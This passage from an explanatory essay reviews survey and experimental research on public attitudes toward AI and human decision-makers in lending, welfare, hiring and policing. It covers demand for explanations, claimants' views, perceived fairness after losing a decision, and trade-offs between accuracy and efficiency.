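The survey also asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to say what explanation they would want. If AI had made the decision, 63% wanted a list of all the factors and how much each had mattered, compared with 61% if people had made it. The demand for reasons seems to depend little on whether a machine made the decision.

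Resistance to automated decisions persists even as more people use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, of whom 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in a late 2024 survey. The researchers asked about decisions on jobs, loans, university places, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide alone, and roughly half (45% to 54%) thought it should play no part. About a third would let it assist with hiring if a person had the final say. The survey did not use a random sample, but the results are too lopsided for that to change the overall finding.

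A poll by Johns Hopkins University found that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in settings such as courts and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). This is different from a right to human review. Ruth might reach a person at the agency who can read her the debt letter but cannot cancel the debt.

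### Claimants and everybody else

National averages can hide the views of the people a system affects most. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in Britain and the United States about AI that decides benefit claims faster but makes more mistakes. The public overall would accept a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept AI.

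People who did not claim benefits also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept more errors in exchange for faster decisions. They did so even when the researchers paid them for guessing accurately, so a lack of effort does not fully explain the mistake. People who depend on a benefit have the most to gain from a quick decision but also the most to lose from a wrong one, and outsiders seem to notice the gain more readily than the risk. A minister who used a national poll to set an acceptable error rate could easily set it higher than claimants would accept.

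The British survey had similar results. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 63% of the public were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% of people on low incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills. These differences are small, but the institute thinks its sample probably contained too few digitally excluded people. The survey also found that 71% of Black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, 12 percentage points above the national figure, although only 198 Black people took part.

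### When the machine seems fairer

In surveys, people mostly say they want a person to decide. To test whether they judge a decision differently when a person has made it, researchers describe the same decision to all participants but tell some that a person made it and others that software did.

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six such experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a dispute at work. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute, for or against them. Later experiments used other workplace decisions, such as who gets resources and who is to blame, and included working adults in the United States and an international online sample.

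People who won thought the decision fair whether a person or AI had made it, but people who lost thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, if AI had made it. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has no emotions. An intern who loses when a manager decides may wonder whether the manager dislikes him, but he is unlikely to suspect that of a computer. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased.

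People also tend to prefer a machine when they expect prejudice from a person. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 54% of Americans who saw racial discrimination in hiring and performance reviews as a problem thought AI would make hiring and reviews fairer, while 13% thought it would make them worse. They also describe a study in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be judged by an algorithm, but lost this preference when they learned that it had been trained on past human decisions.

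Other experiments have found that people see AI as less fair than a person, often because they think it ignores individual circumstances. But in *Artificial fairness?*, participants read about police decisions and rated how unbiased the officer had been, and on average it made no difference whether an algorithm was involved. They did rate a decision as less biased if it had turned out well, even though a search that happens to find a weapon is just as biased as one that finds nothing if the officer had the same reasons for both.

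These results are consistent with the surveys, because a person can object to automated hiring in general and still find a rejection by software less insulting than one by a manager. The experiments differ from real life, since losing an imaginary dispute has no real consequences. Somebody who cannot pay the rent because of a real decision may care less about who made it.

If the result does hold for real decisions, automation could lead fewer people to challenge refusals, because people are less likely to challenge a refusal they think is fair. Choi and Chao see this as an advantage for employers, because disputed decisions are costly. But when the software is wrong, as it was about Ruth's wages, people who should object could be discouraged from doing so because they believe it is impartial. An agency that automated its debt notices might then receive fewer complaints without making fewer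 mistakes.

### Approval and accuracy

Surveys are the best way to learn whether people know their rights and what they would prefer. They are less reliable on whether people would complain, because saying so takes less effort than complaining, but questions about past complaints, like Invior's, help. Surveys cannot show whether human review makes decisions more accurate, because respondents have not seen the files and don't know how often reviewers are right. Gallup found that Americans in 2026 still thought AI did worse than people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, although fewer thought so about financial advice. These answers reflect AI's reputation, which can improve or decline without any change in a particular lender's software.

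Preferences also depend on whether people see figures for accuracy. In the British survey, only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, but respondents were not told how much accuracy they would give up to get one. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 people choose between pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, for bank loans or for releasing defendants before trial. The descriptions included the share of borrowers who defaulted or defendants who committed crimes, and how often the decision-maker wrongly judged white and minority people to be a risk.

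Efficiency, meaning few defaults or crimes, influenced these choices more than any other performance measure. Equal error rates for white and minority people influenced them least. But the participants were choosing a system for other people, and an applicant whom the bank had wrongly refused might have ranked these measures differently. The experiment also did not offer a combination of software and human reviewer, which most of the laws on human review require.

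Surveying people who have been through a review does not solve the problem either, because a favourable outcome makes any process seem fairer. Suppose Ruth's agency hired the reviewer from the worked example who clears 40% of flags at random. She would clear 1,960 honest claimants and 640 fraudsters, and all 2,600 would probably say in a survey that the human check had worked well.
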